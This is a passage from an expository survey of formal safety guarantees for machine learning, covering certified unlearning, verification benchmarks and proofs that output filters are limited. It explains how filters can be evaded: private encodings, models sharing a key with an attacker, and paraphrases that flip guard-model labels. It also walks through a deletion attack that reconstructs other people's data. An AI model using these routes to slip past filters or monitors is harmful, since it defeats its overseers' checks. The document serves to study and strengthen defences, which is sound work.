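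Deletion requests have the same problem. If Maria asks a company to delete her emails, a certified method can remove their influence on the model while the model still learns the diagnosis from her sister's emails. The mathematics is the same as for the 990 documents, but the remaining emails belong to someone else, who may not want them deleted.

### Traces of deleted data and risks to the rest

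Hsu and colleagues looked for traces that ordinary tests of unlearning might miss. They made many copies of each forgotten image with tiny random changes, and compared how often an unlearned classifier and a retrained one labelled the copies correctly. If the unlearned classifier labels 80 of 100 copies correctly and the retrained one labels 50 correctly, the ratio is 1.6. They call a ratio above 1 "residual knowledge", and found it for more than 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images using changes too small to notice.

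Only one of the eight existing methods tested on the full CIFAR-10 collection has a formal guarantee, so this figure isn't strong evidence against certified unlearning. The (ε, δ) definition also covers altered images, because a model's answer to any image can be computed from the model. But the definition compares probabilities over many training runs, so a particular unlearned model can still differ from a particular retrained one.

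Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement near a forgotten example is "inevitable" under certain assumptions, including that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. "Inevitable" overstates the result, because for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the theorem guarantees only about a 0.003% chance of disagreement. They can reduce residual knowledge by training the classifier not to recognise altered copies, but this tends to increase ε, which makes the classifier easier to distinguish from a retrained one.

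A small change to a model's weights can also bring back forgotten knowledge. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers, calls such forgetting "shallow" and reports it in many methods for both images and text. The paper also derives a limit on how much knowledge such a change can recover after certified unlearning.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfect retraining can expose the data of people who never asked for deletion. Suppose five employees earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand dollars, and their employer publishes the median, 50. Alice, who earns 70, asks the employer to delete her salary. Four salaries remain, and the employer publishes the lower of the two middle values, 40, as the new median. Alice now knows that a colleague earns exactly 40 thousand dollars, which she couldn't have learned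 without the deletion.

The median reveals someone's salary even before the deletion, so the example may seem unfair. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct tasks that an algorithm can perform once with strong privacy. In one, the algorithm counts how many times each value appears in the data and publishes the approximate number of values whose count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker owns many copies of each value, always in a multiple of three, and wants to know which values other people have contributed.

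1. The attacker chooses a group of values and deletes two copies of each, which leaves a remainder of 1.
2. If another person has contributed one of those values, its remainder is 2 instead, so the published count shows roughly how many values in the group came from other people.
3. The attacker deletes one more copy of each value, which restores the multiples of three, and repeats the process with another group.

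After enough groups, the attacker can reconstruct nearly all the other data. This version requires far more records than the attacker recovers, but Cohen and colleagues prove that very few are enough for another task. The theorem shows that a guarantee of closeness to retraining can't rule out such leaks. It doesn't show that deletions from language models leak data in practice, because these tasks are artificial and the attacker has to see the results after each deletion.

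Their alternative definition protects the people whose data remains after deletions. An attacker who sees the first result and then requests deletions must learn nothing more about the remaining data than the first result and the deleted values already reveal. Some existing unlearning algorithms satisfy this definition. It also permits exact sums and public noticeboards, which several earlier privacy definitions ruled out.

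## How often the proved property is a stand-in

Whether a proved property is a stand-in depends on the harm as well as the theorem. For example, certified unlearning is suited to deleting a patient's record but not to removing a dangerous skill.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the proved property is a stand-in, but two well-defined collections give a partial answer. The first is the 3,008 specifications in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers. At least 69% of them concern small regions around individual data points, and about 10% state the unwanted outcome itself. The second is a set of 16 papers on certified text classifiers. Their guarantees all cover either edits to words and characters or small regions of vectors, and none covers paraphrases of whole sentences.

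### Direct guarantees and two kinds of proxy

A guarantee is direct if the proved property is the absence of the harm. For example, if a program crashes whenever it receives an invalid file, a decoder that produces only valid files prevents those crashes. A proof that a motor never receives a command outside its safe range is also direct. A direct guarantee can still fail if its assumptions are false.

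All other guarantees prove a proxy. A proxy is measured if someone has tested how often the property fails to match the harm. Erase-and-check, for instance, depends on a checker, and its developers measured how often that checker misses known harmful requests. A measured proxy can still be a bad one, as Tramèr and colleagues showed for a certified digit classifier. The measurement is also an average, so an attacker can look for the cases in which the proxy fails.

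A proxy is unmeasured if no such test is known. An audit can supply one, as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy's audit did for six prompt defences in August 2026.

| Guarantee | Covered set | Proved property | Who or what decides | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned words | Every reply | No listed word appears | String matching | Measured |
| Pixel certificates | Images within a certified radius | The label stays the same | The classifier | Measured for digits, unmeasured for photographs |
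| Listed image changes | Rotation, blur and others, within stated ranges | The label stays the same | The classifier | Measured |
| Erase-and-check | Recognised requests with up to d added tokens | The filter rejects the prompt | A checker | Measured |
| Edit certificates | Texts within a stated number of edits | The label stays the same | The classifier | Unmeasured |
| Verified aircraft networks | Encounters within stated ranges | The network avoids one piece of advice | The network's scores | Measured |
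| Verified text classifiers | Vectors in a box around a sentence's variants | The label stays correct | The original sentence's label | Measured |
| Decoding constraints | Every finished output | The output obeys a grammar, type rule or range | A program | Direct for invalid files and out-of-range commands |
| VALID | Each text in a forbidden sample | Its probability stays below a bound | The developers' sample | Unmeasured |
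| BEAVER | All answers to one prompt | The probability of passing a check lies between two bounds | A checker | Depends on the checker |
| Near access-freeness | Every prompt and output | No output is much likelier than under a "safe" model | A model trained without the work | Unmeasured |
| Certified unlearning | Every forget set | The result resembles a retrained model | The retrained model | Direct for one person's record, measured for knowledge |

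For photographs, researchers have measured how often certified answers are wrong, but apparently not what share of real attacks and accidents fall inside the certified ball. In BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues let the user supply any checker that always gives the same verdict on the same text, so whether the proved property is a stand-in depends on the checker. If the harm is the release of an email address from a known list, a search for those addresses is a nearly direct test. A toxicity classifier is a proxy, and its value depends on how often it misses toxic text.

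### The specifications in the 2026 competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 30 benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each benchmark pairs networks with specifications that the competing verifiers try to prove or refute within a time limit.

Many of the specifications require local robustness, meaning that the network gives the correct label to every input within a stated distance of an example. Others describe what a system should do, such as keep a power line within its limits. The organisers don't sort their specifications this way, so the split in the table is based on the description of each benchmark.

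| What the specifications state | Benchmarks | Specifications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness around data points | 11 | 2,081 | 69% |
| Behaviour in physical or task terms | 7 | 379 | 13% |
| Some of each | 2 | 61 | 2% |
| Artificial problems for testing verifiers | 3 | 192 | 6% |
| No description yet | 7 | 295 | 10% |

Whatever the missing descriptions turn out to contain, local robustness makes up between 69% and 81% of the specifications.

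Some benchmarks are motivated by physical changes, but their specifications cover only small changes to each input. The traffic sign benchmark mentions shade, faded colours and objects that block the view, but its specifications allow each pixel to change by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units, which would not include a branch across the sign. MetaRoom, a benchmark for a robot whose camera moves, allows movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees, and turns them into a range of values for each pixel.

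The task-based specifications are not all direct either. Four of the seven benchmarks, with 288 specifications, come close enough to the unwanted outcome to count:

- A network that predicts settings for a power grid must not exceed the limits on lines, generators and voltages by more than a tolerance.
- A controlled system that starts in a safe state must stay in safe states.
- A drone's controller must be stable.
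- Networks that help run databases and video streaming must keep their prediction errors within bounds, and some must give larger outputs for larger inputs.

Even these depend on simplified physics. The drone benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, and the changes in electricity demand in the power-grid benchmark don't exactly follow physical laws.

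In the other three, the proved property is a proxy. The ten aircraft properties concern advice, and Bak and Tran found that this advice does not always prevent a collision. In a benchmark for generated road images, the picture must show a vehicle at the requested distance, but a second network estimates that distance. The property in the last benchmark is that a controller for taxiing aircraft stays close to a simpler linear model. This could be a useful step in a proof about taxiing, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

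| Class | Specifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 288 | 10% |
| Measured proxy | 1,064 | 35% |
| Unmeasured proxy | 1,108 | 37% |
| Not classified (mixed, artificial or without a description) | 548 | 18% |

The measured share is high because one benchmark, safeNLP, accounts for 1,054 of the 1,064 measured specifications. Its specifications are boxes around sentences and their variants. They count as measured because Casadio and colleagues, some of whom also proposed the benchmark, tested how many reworded sentences fall inside such boxes. The other ten measured specifications are the aircraft properties. No image benchmark's description includes a comparable test.

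The mix of properties has changed little since 2025. All 25 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues listed that year remained in 2026, and ten of them test for local robustness. Of the five additions, one tests for local robustness and four have no description yet. Two of those four are new versions of the aircraft benchmark and one concerns adaptive cruise control, so the share of task-based specifications may be growing.

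### Sixteen papers on text classifiers

Casadio and colleagues also summarise 16 papers on certified text classifiers, published between 2019 and 2023. According to their tables, twelve papers define the covered set by edits to the text. The edits change only words in ten of these papers and also change characters in the other two. The remaining four papers use balls of vectors around an embedding. One of those four arguably belongs in the first group, because Casadio and colleagues describe its method, DeepT, as designed for attacks that replace words with synonyms.

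It is harder to count how many papers checked that the edits preserve meaning. Casadio and colleagues write that some tried to ensure that the correct label survives the edits and others did not, but they name only one that did, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, so the number is at least one of 16. The question doesn't arise for every paper. One proves that deleting words does not make the classifier more confident, which is a sensible requirement because deletion removes information.

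They are clearer about coverage, and report that no earlier paper gave the share of reworded sentences that fall inside its verified regions. By that test, all 16 papers prove a stand-in property without measuring its link to meaning, although a paper that checked its labels has measured part of that link.

Half of the papers used film reviews from IMDB. A mistake there means misjudging a review, so researchers can't use this data to measure how well a guarantee prevents harm. Only one paper used data that Casadio and colleagues consider safety-critical, a set of toxic comments.

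### How far the counts reach

The number of specifications in a benchmark is a poor measure of its importance. The organisers limit each benchmark to about six hours, so it can include more specifications if each takes less time. The safeNLP benchmark fills the six hours with 1,080 specifications of 20 seconds each, while a benchmark with a much larger image network has only 18. Without safeNLP, the share of specifications that cover local robustness falls from 69% to 53%. Specifications also differ in scope, since one in the benchmark on safe states covers every state in a wide range, while one for an image classifier covers only inputs close to a single picture.

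Counting benchmarks instead gives 11 of 30 for local robustness and seven for physical or task behaviour. This comparison may be fairer, because the competition weights every benchmark equally in its scores.

The people who build verifiers also influence which benchmarks the competition includes. The team behind αβ-CROWN, which won in 2026, proposed seven of the 23 benchmarks that have descriptions. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. All 30 benchmarks counted towards a score in one of the two tracks, but researchers may not bother to propose a property that few tools can handle.

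Casadio and colleagues' tables have their own bias, because they chose the papers to compare with their method, and the newest paper is from 2023. Later work on text hasn't obviously moved away from edits. AdaptDel (2025) still counts edits, and two of the 2026 methods use synonym lists.

Neither collection includes decoding constraints, which are direct more often than the other methods. Several large AI companies use these constraints to enforce customers' schemas, so if we counted guarantees by how often people use them instead of how often researchers publish them, we might find that most are direct. The 10% figure therefore describes one competition, not AI safety guarantees in general.

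Specialists who have not counted studies describe the field similarly. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for writing and checking specifications, concludes that verification research "remains primarily centered on robustness properties". A broader count could start from the studies in Newcomb and Ochoa's systematic review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*.

### Why researchers prove proxies

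A specification of local robustness needs only a labelled example and a distance. For the traffic-sign benchmark, researchers picked three images at random for each of three networks and combined each image with five distances, which gave 45 specifications without anyone having to define what makes a picture a stop sign. *The CAISAR Platform* says the field emphasises local robustness because it is always well defined, whereas a description of correct behaviour for images and text is often impractical or impossible to write. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) also says that researchers verify local robustness more often than global robustness, which concerns all inputs, because local robustness is easier to specify.

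Proxies also make results comparable. Two research groups can test the same network at the same distance and compare how much their verifiers prove. The competition awards ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so its organisers need an objective way to settle disputes. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the counterexample through the network and check the numbers.

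Even checking a counterexample takes some care, because computers round numbers differently. Since 2026, a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 has earned full points, but it can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. A dispute over dangerous advice would be far harder to settle. Even with the short robot questions, the two people who checked the paraphrases often disagreed.

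A proxy also takes little work to test. A program can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, while testing medical advice requires a doctor to review every answer.

These advantages don't make the result useful to the person who deploys a network. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that designers would ideally like to know about all the relevant balls and are typically not interested in just one. According to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), regions around reference examples may not contain any of the test data, so a network could pass every such check without anything being proved about new inputs.

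Once a field has settled on a proxy, its tools can make other properties harder to state. The competition's original file format, VNN-LIB, suited local robustness but could not directly express a rule linking a network's outputs to its inputs. Researchers comparing the taxiing controller with a linear model had to add a connection that copied the inputs to the output. Researchers working on power grids had to build the calculation of violated limits into the network because the format had no sine or cosine.

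A version released in 2026 removes many of these limits and can also describe properties that involve several networks. Every benchmark in the main track is now available in the new format, and four of the five new benchmarks exist only in that format.

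## Why exact guarantees about meaning are hard

Researchers often prove guarantees about proxies for harm because harm itself is difficult to define. But even with a perfect definition, exact guarantees about meaning would still be hard. Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, such guarantees are impossible or need too much computation. Real systems don't always meet those assumptions, and a company that can accept a weaker guarantee can often avoid these limits.

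### Programs that a model writes

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program, a result now called Rice's theorem. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program does when it runs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. A company therefore can't build a filter that stops every program that would delete a user's files and passes every other program.

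The proof shows that the filter could be used to solve a problem that has no solution:

1. Take any program Q that only calculates, and write a new program that runs Q and then deletes the files.
2. The new program deletes the files only if Q eventually stops, so the filter's verdict reveals whether Q stops.
3. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the filter can't exist.

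Q might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stop when it finds one. To judge the new program, the filter would have to settle the conjecture.

Glukhov and colleagues applied the theorem to language-model filters in 2023. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) showed that if a model can produce any text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and nothing else exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. A list of banned words meets this condition, but a ban on harmful programs doesn't, so any filter that blocks every harmful program also blocks infinitely many harmless texts. If it blocked only finitely many, engineers could list them as exceptions and obtain a perfect filter.

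The theorem still allows a filter that is sound but not complete, such as a type checker. A typical type checker rejects a program with the instruction "if n × n is less than 0, divide the word 'cat' by 2", even though the faulty division never happens, because no whole number n has a negative square. The company could reject every program that contains a command to delete files. If programs have no other way to delete files, this filter is sound, but it also rejects programs that would never run the command.

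Rice's theorem also places no limit on a program's length or running time, but real models have an output limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ outputs of full length. Because this number is finite, a table with the correct verdict for each output exists mathematically, though nobody could write it down. Amer and colleagues point out that no algorithm can produce the correct filter for every output limit, but a good filter for one particular limit may still be possible and may even require little computation.

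A company can also check what a program does instead of predicting it. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it sees each action before it happens and can stop it. The monitor doesn't help when the harm lies in text the program writes for someone else, because it then has to judge the text.

Most text isn't a program, so the theorem has little to do with text such as medical advice. Amer and colleagues extend it to messages, but only for a reader unlike any person, one who carries out any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They stress that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

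Other researchers apply Rice's theorem to the AI model itself. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model meets a given standard of behaviour. They recommend building guarantees into a model's design, including one that it always halts. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this helps only with one fixed, finite system at a time, and that even then checking it may take an impractical amount of computation. For example, a language model with an output limit always halts, yet nobody can verify a full-size one.

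Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system that rewrites itself will stay safe. A system could still be designed to adopt only new versions that come with a checked proof of safety. Such a system would miss some safe improvements but accept no unsafe ones, as long as the specification of "safe" was right. In Gumbau Mezquita's view, methods like this must give up some generality, speed or exactness.

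### A reader with a private code

Glukhov and colleagues also wanted a result that would hold for outputs of limited length, so they proved a theorem about codes. An encoded text conveys the same content as the original to anyone who can decode it. They therefore require a filter that forbids a string x to also forbid g(x), the result of applying a reversible encoding g, whenever the reader knows how to undo g. The filter has no information about which encodings the reader can undo. Under these conditions, the filter must permit either every string or none.

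Suppose the permitted set contains a string p but not a string f. A reversible encoding can swap these two strings and leave all others unchanged. A reader who knows this encoding can recover f from p, so the filter must forbid p. This contradicts the assumption that p is permitted.

Suppose a filter has to keep the date of a surprise party secret, and two guests have agreed that "Bring an umbrella" means the party is on Friday. The sentence then reveals the date to them and to nobody else. They could have chosen any sentence, so a filter that has to work for every possible pair of guests must block everything.

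The proof assumes that the model can apply any encoding a user requests. But most encodings have no description shorter than a complete table of strings, which would be far too long for a prompt. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that current models may not meet this assumption, but they expect models that can run code to come closer.

The proof also assumes that a reader might know any decoding, including the one that swaps p and f. But a reader can use that decoding only if they already have f, so they would learn very little from p. Glukhov and colleagues concede that a real attacker would usually need an encoding that doesn't require knowing the output in advance. Such encodings exist, so the problem is real, but they are a small fraction of those the theorem allows.

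The theorem also assumes that the filter checks only the output. A filter that checks the prompt as well might detect the request to encode something, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover such filters.

This result is consistent with the finding that a perfect filter exists for any output limit, because the two define "forbidden" differently. Amer and colleagues start from a fixed set of forbidden strings, whereas in the theorem about codes, whether a string is forbidden depends on who reads it.

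### Guarantees that name a reader

The meaning of a text depends on its reader, even when the text isn't written in code. "Take the same dose as yesterday" may be good advice for a patient who took two tablets and fatal for one who took twenty. A guarantee about meaning therefore has to specify who the reader is and what they already know.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define such a guarantee. The reader wants the answer to a forbidden question and starts with some degree of belief in each possible answer. If the model's replies change the reader's belief in a forbidden answer from b to c, the leak is

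c × ln(c/b),

summed over all the forbidden answers. Suppose the question has four options and the reader's belief in the correct one rises from 0.25 to 0.9. The leak is then about 1.15. If the belief rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leak is only about 0.02, because the reader still thinks the answer is almost certainly wrong.

The guarantee caps the expected leak at ε for every reader in a stated collection, whatever they ask. A company can achieve this by returning the model's reply with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the largest expected leak from one question. If that largest leak is 1.15 and ε is 0.1, t is about 8.7%. Honest users would then get an empty reply more than nine times out of ten on any question where the company applies the rule.

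This guarantee does cover what people learn, but it is demanding to meet, and someone has to work out the largest possible leak. Glukhov, Han and colleagues also prove that any method that meets it can be very useful to an honest reader only if what that reader wants to know differs enough from what is forbidden. The guarantee doesn't cover readers outside the collection. Someone who already knows most of the answer might learn the rest from a reply that would be uninformative to other people.

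### Several outputs together

Pieces of information that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. A proof that each output is permissible therefore doesn't show that all the outputs one person receives are permissible together, and a filter that examines one output at a time can't account for what else that person has.

The guarantee about leaks quickly becomes restrictive as the number of questions grows. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each reply leaks at most ε, then k replies leak at most kε, plus a term for any dependence between the replies. In the simplest case, where that term is zero, limiting the total leak to at most 0.1 over 100 questions means each reply may leak at most 0.001. In the example above, the company could then return fewer than one real reply in a thousand. It would also need to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person.

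The same problem affects systems made of several AI agents. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models a system as a set of capabilities with rules for how they combine. Suppose one agent can create payments and another can approve them. Neither can send money alone, but together they can, which is why many companies give the two tasks to different people. If sending money without a human check is forbidden, the pair is unsafe even though each agent is safe alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, but argues that companies now build AI systems from separately checked parts, and those checks don't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

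Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks using several tools included a step that needed more than one capability at once. Such steps are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Engineers can still check the whole system under the theorem if they can list the capabilities and the rules, because a fast algorithm can then calculate everything the combination can do. For text, nobody has a list of the rules by which facts combine in a reader's mind.

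Combining pieces also requires knowledge. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, a model that supplies single letters reveals nothing, because anyone who can arrange them into a forbidden text must already know the text. The loss of protection depends on how much of the harm lies in the pieces and how much in knowing how to combine them.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Rice's theorem concerns questions that no algorithm can answer, but a filter can also fail because the answer takes too long to compute. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved results of this kind in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), later revised as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

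Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. If such a filter accepts 99% of the innocent prompts, it also accepts about 99% of the adversarial ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. The revised version also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Unlike Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about codes, this result doesn't need the model and the user to share a secret.

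The 2025 version includes stronger results for when the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, one-way functions are enough to defeat every efficient filter, including filters more powerful than the model. If the model has a public key instead, the proof requires public-key encryption.

A further theorem shows that for any ordinary model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. The harm might become apparent only when somebody acts on the output. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients.

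These theorems show only that some models defeat every fast filter. The researchers built those models for the proofs, and Ball and colleagues accepted in 2025 that the models' behaviour may be contrived. They argued that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and the 2026 version of their paper cites a follow-up attack that worked on several commercial models. That attack is evidence that the concern is practical, but it doesn't show that no filter could protect those models.

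Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that companies must use at least as much computation for safety as for capability. The first conclusion is convincing for a regulator who wants one fast filter guaranteed to work with any model, including an untrusted one, but less so for a company that filters a model it trained and can inspect. The theorem about prompts requires a large variety of innocent prompts, so it doesn't apply to a service that accepts only a short list of approved questions. The researchers also note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, for example if a model must not reveal any email address on a known list.

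### Guarantees that remain possible

One way around these results is to restrict which programs the model can write. If every program must finish within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, a filter can decide whether a program is harmful on a given input by running it in isolation. The restriction has to limit what programs can compute, because Rice's theorem would still apply if it only limited their layout.

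For prose, a company can allow only approved replies. If there are 1,000 of them, each reply conveys at most about ten bits. Replies from many conversations can still add up to a long message, and Glukhov and colleagues show that even two permitted replies are enough in principle. If the company also approves the prompts, people could check whole conversations, but 1,000 approved exchanges can form a billion different three-exchange conversations.

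Another option is a checker that is sound but incomplete, meaning that it blocks everything forbidden but also some harmless material. Amer and colleagues argue that blocking harmless material can itself be a safety problem, for instance when a filter withholds a warning or a remedy. A company might want a sound filter that also passes every permitted text somebody may need. If any permitted text could be needed, the filter would have to be perfect, which is impossible when no algorithm can decide what is forbidden. A weaker requirement, that at least one helpful text gets through for each need, may still be achievable.

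A company can also give up certainty and state an error rate. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed distribution of outputs, some sound filter blocks harmless outputs as rarely as the company likes. It passes only a long enough finite list of permitted texts. When the forbidden set is undecidable, no algorithm can construct this list for every distribution.

They recommend stating an error rate together with the expected use and the kind of attacker. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden output past the filter half the time. At ten million requests a day, the filter lets through about 500 forbidden outputs daily, even if it makes no errors on other requests.

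## Ways to state guarantees about meaning

A company can prove guarantees about harm itself if it accepts an error rate, a narrower task or an explicit assumption about the world. Such guarantees can cover dangerous advice directly, rather than listed words or distances between vectors. But each one depends on something the proof doesn't establish, which people have to measure, choose or believe.

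| Approach | What the guarantee limits | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the checker | The share of replies that are harmful | The miss rate |
| Let people judge a sample | The share of replies that are harmful | The judges, and that future cases resemble the sample |
| Use a generative model | The effect of changes such as rain | The model's pictures of rain |
| Restrict the answers | Whether an answer meets an exact definition | The definition |
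| Model the world | Harmful outcomes | The model of the world |
| Model the reader | What a reader learns | The assumptions about readers |

### Measuring what the checker misses

Methods such as BEAVER can bound the probability that a checker flags a reply as harmful. The checker's miss rate turns that into a bound on harm. If the miss rate is m, the checker flags a share 1 − m of the harmful replies, and perhaps some harmless ones as well. Therefore

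P(flagged) ≥ (1 − m) · P(harm),

and dividing by 1 − m gives

P(harm) ≤ P(flagged) / (1 − m).

False alarms loosen this bound but can't invalidate it. The table shows the result when the checker flags at most 0.1% of replies.

| Miss rate | Harmful replies, at most | Harmful replies that pass a filter, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.105% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 9.9% |

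The last column applies if the company withholds every flagged reply, so that only the missed share m of the harmful ones gets through. The flagging rate has to be measured before filtering. After filtering it is zero, so the formula would give a harmful share of zero even though the harmful replies that the checker missed would remain.

A checker that misses half of all harmful replies only doubles the bound, so a rough estimate of m is enough if m is low. But a very high m is hard to rule out, because m depends on which harmful replies the model produces. Suppose a checker misses 2% of crude harmful replies and 90% of politely worded ones. Its miss rate is about 5% on a test collection where 3% of the texts are polite. If nearly all of the model's own harmful replies are polite, the miss rate is close to 90%, and the correct bound is about 1% instead of 0.105%.

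Measuring m on the model's own replies takes a lot of work, because doctors would have to find harmful replies without the checker's help. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, they would need to read about 200,000 to find 200. By then they would have a direct estimate of the harm rate and wouldn't need the checker. Testing checkers on existing collections of harmful texts takes less work, but those texts may be easier to recognise.

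Rewording a reply can change its safety score. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models, which are trained to judge a chatbot's replies. In one example, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41 and labelled it unsafe.

In the main test, a language model paraphrased a set of responses and discarded any paraphrase it classified as changing the meaning. Depending on the guard model, 36% to 75% of the responses it had confidently labelled unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. Fewer than 1% of the responses it had confidently labelled safe had a paraphrase that it labelled unsafe.

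These figures show that a miss rate measured on one set of wordings may be much too low for another, especially if an attacker can try several. They are not miss rates themselves, because the original label may have been wrong and a response counted if even one paraphrase changed its label. Round values such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that few responses were in the unsafe group.

Pinneri and Louizos reduced the problem by training guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. For the smaller ShieldGemma model, the average share of responses whose label changed fell from 35.0% to 6.5%, but accuracy on a benchmark with human labels rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%. A guard model can even become more consistent while getting worse at detecting unsafe responses. When the training target was the average score across paraphrases, the models changed their labels less often,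 but seemingly because they drifted towards labelling everything "safe", which would raise the miss rate.

### Letting people judge a sample

A company can avoid relying on the checker by having people judge a random sample of replies. If a share p of replies is harmful, the chance of drawing n harmless replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So if doctors read 3,000 independent replies and find no harm, the company can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of replies are harmful. The limit is roughly 3/n, so supporting a claim of less than one in a million would take about three million replies with no harm found.

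Doctors also miss some dangerous replies. If they miss 20% of them, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, by the same formula as for a checker.

The result applies only to cases like those in the sample. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a failure. The paper concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. ("Probably" means about 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would take three million miles without a failure.) If other drivers learn that the car always gives way and start to drive more aggressively around it, the estimate may no longer hold.

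Conformal risk control uses a labelled sample to set a filter's threshold. Suppose a checker gives each draft reply a danger score, and a filter withholds drafts that score above the threshold. The company using the filter wants at most a 0.5% probability that a draft is harmful and passes.

1. Doctors label 1,999 randomly drawn drafts.
2. For each possible t, a program counts the harmful drafts that would pass.
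3. The company chooses the highest t at which at most nine harmful drafts pass.

The proof counts the next draft as one more member of the group, which makes 2,000. If the company's threshold lets through at most nine harmful drafts among the labelled ones, it lets through at most ten among all 2,000. It therefore can't be higher than the highest threshold that lets through at most ten harmful drafts from the full group. The next draft is equally likely to be any member of the group, so under that highest threshold, the chance that it is harmful and passes is at most 10/2,000, or 0.5%. The company's threshold is no higher, so its risk is no greater.

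The guarantee holds however bad the checker is, but a poor checker forces a low threshold, so users get many refusals. The 0.5% is an average over both possible samples and future drafts, so an unlucky sample can give a worse filter.

Conformal prediction, which Alkhatib and colleagues treat as a special case, limits errors by giving a set of answers instead of one. For example, a diagnostic model might score each past case as one minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. With 999 cases and a permitted error rate of 5%, the limit is the 950th smallest score. For a new patient, the model lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below that limit, and the list includes the true diagnosis with probability at least 95%.

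Both methods require the new case to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. An attacker's prompts break this condition. The filter can also break it, because users who receive a refusal may reword the question and try again, so the drafts after launch differ from those the doctors labelled.

The choice is often between a worst-case proof about a proxy and an average-case proof about the harm. The worst-case proof is more useful against an attacker who stays within the covered set, while the average-case proof is better for estimating how many ordinary patients will get dangerous advice. A guarantee can also combine the two, as erase-and-check does.

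### Generating the covered set

A worst-case proof can come closer to a guarantee about meaning if the set of inputs it covers includes the changes people care about. Certificates for rotation or brightness need a formula for the change, but nobody has a formula for opening a person's eyes in a photograph. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) uses a generative model instead. Its method, GCERT, covers changes in weather, artistic style and facial features.

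A generative model g turns a list of numbers z into an image. Moving z in some direction v might add rain, so the covered set is every image

g(z + δv), for δ between 0 and a chosen maximum.

The verifier then has to show that the classifier's answer stays the same along this line. The method depends on two properties of the generative model. Independence means that moving along v changes only the rain, not the road or the cars. Continuity means that the rain increases gradually, so all the images between light and heavy rain lie on the line.

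Covering a single line makes exact verification practical. A network of ReLU units turns a straight line into a line with a finite number of bends, and a verifier can check each straight piece. Yuan and colleagues report the first complete certification for these kinds of change. For geometric changes such as rotation, the sets they cover are about 60% tighter than the best earlier ones, so they contain fewer images that the change could not produce.

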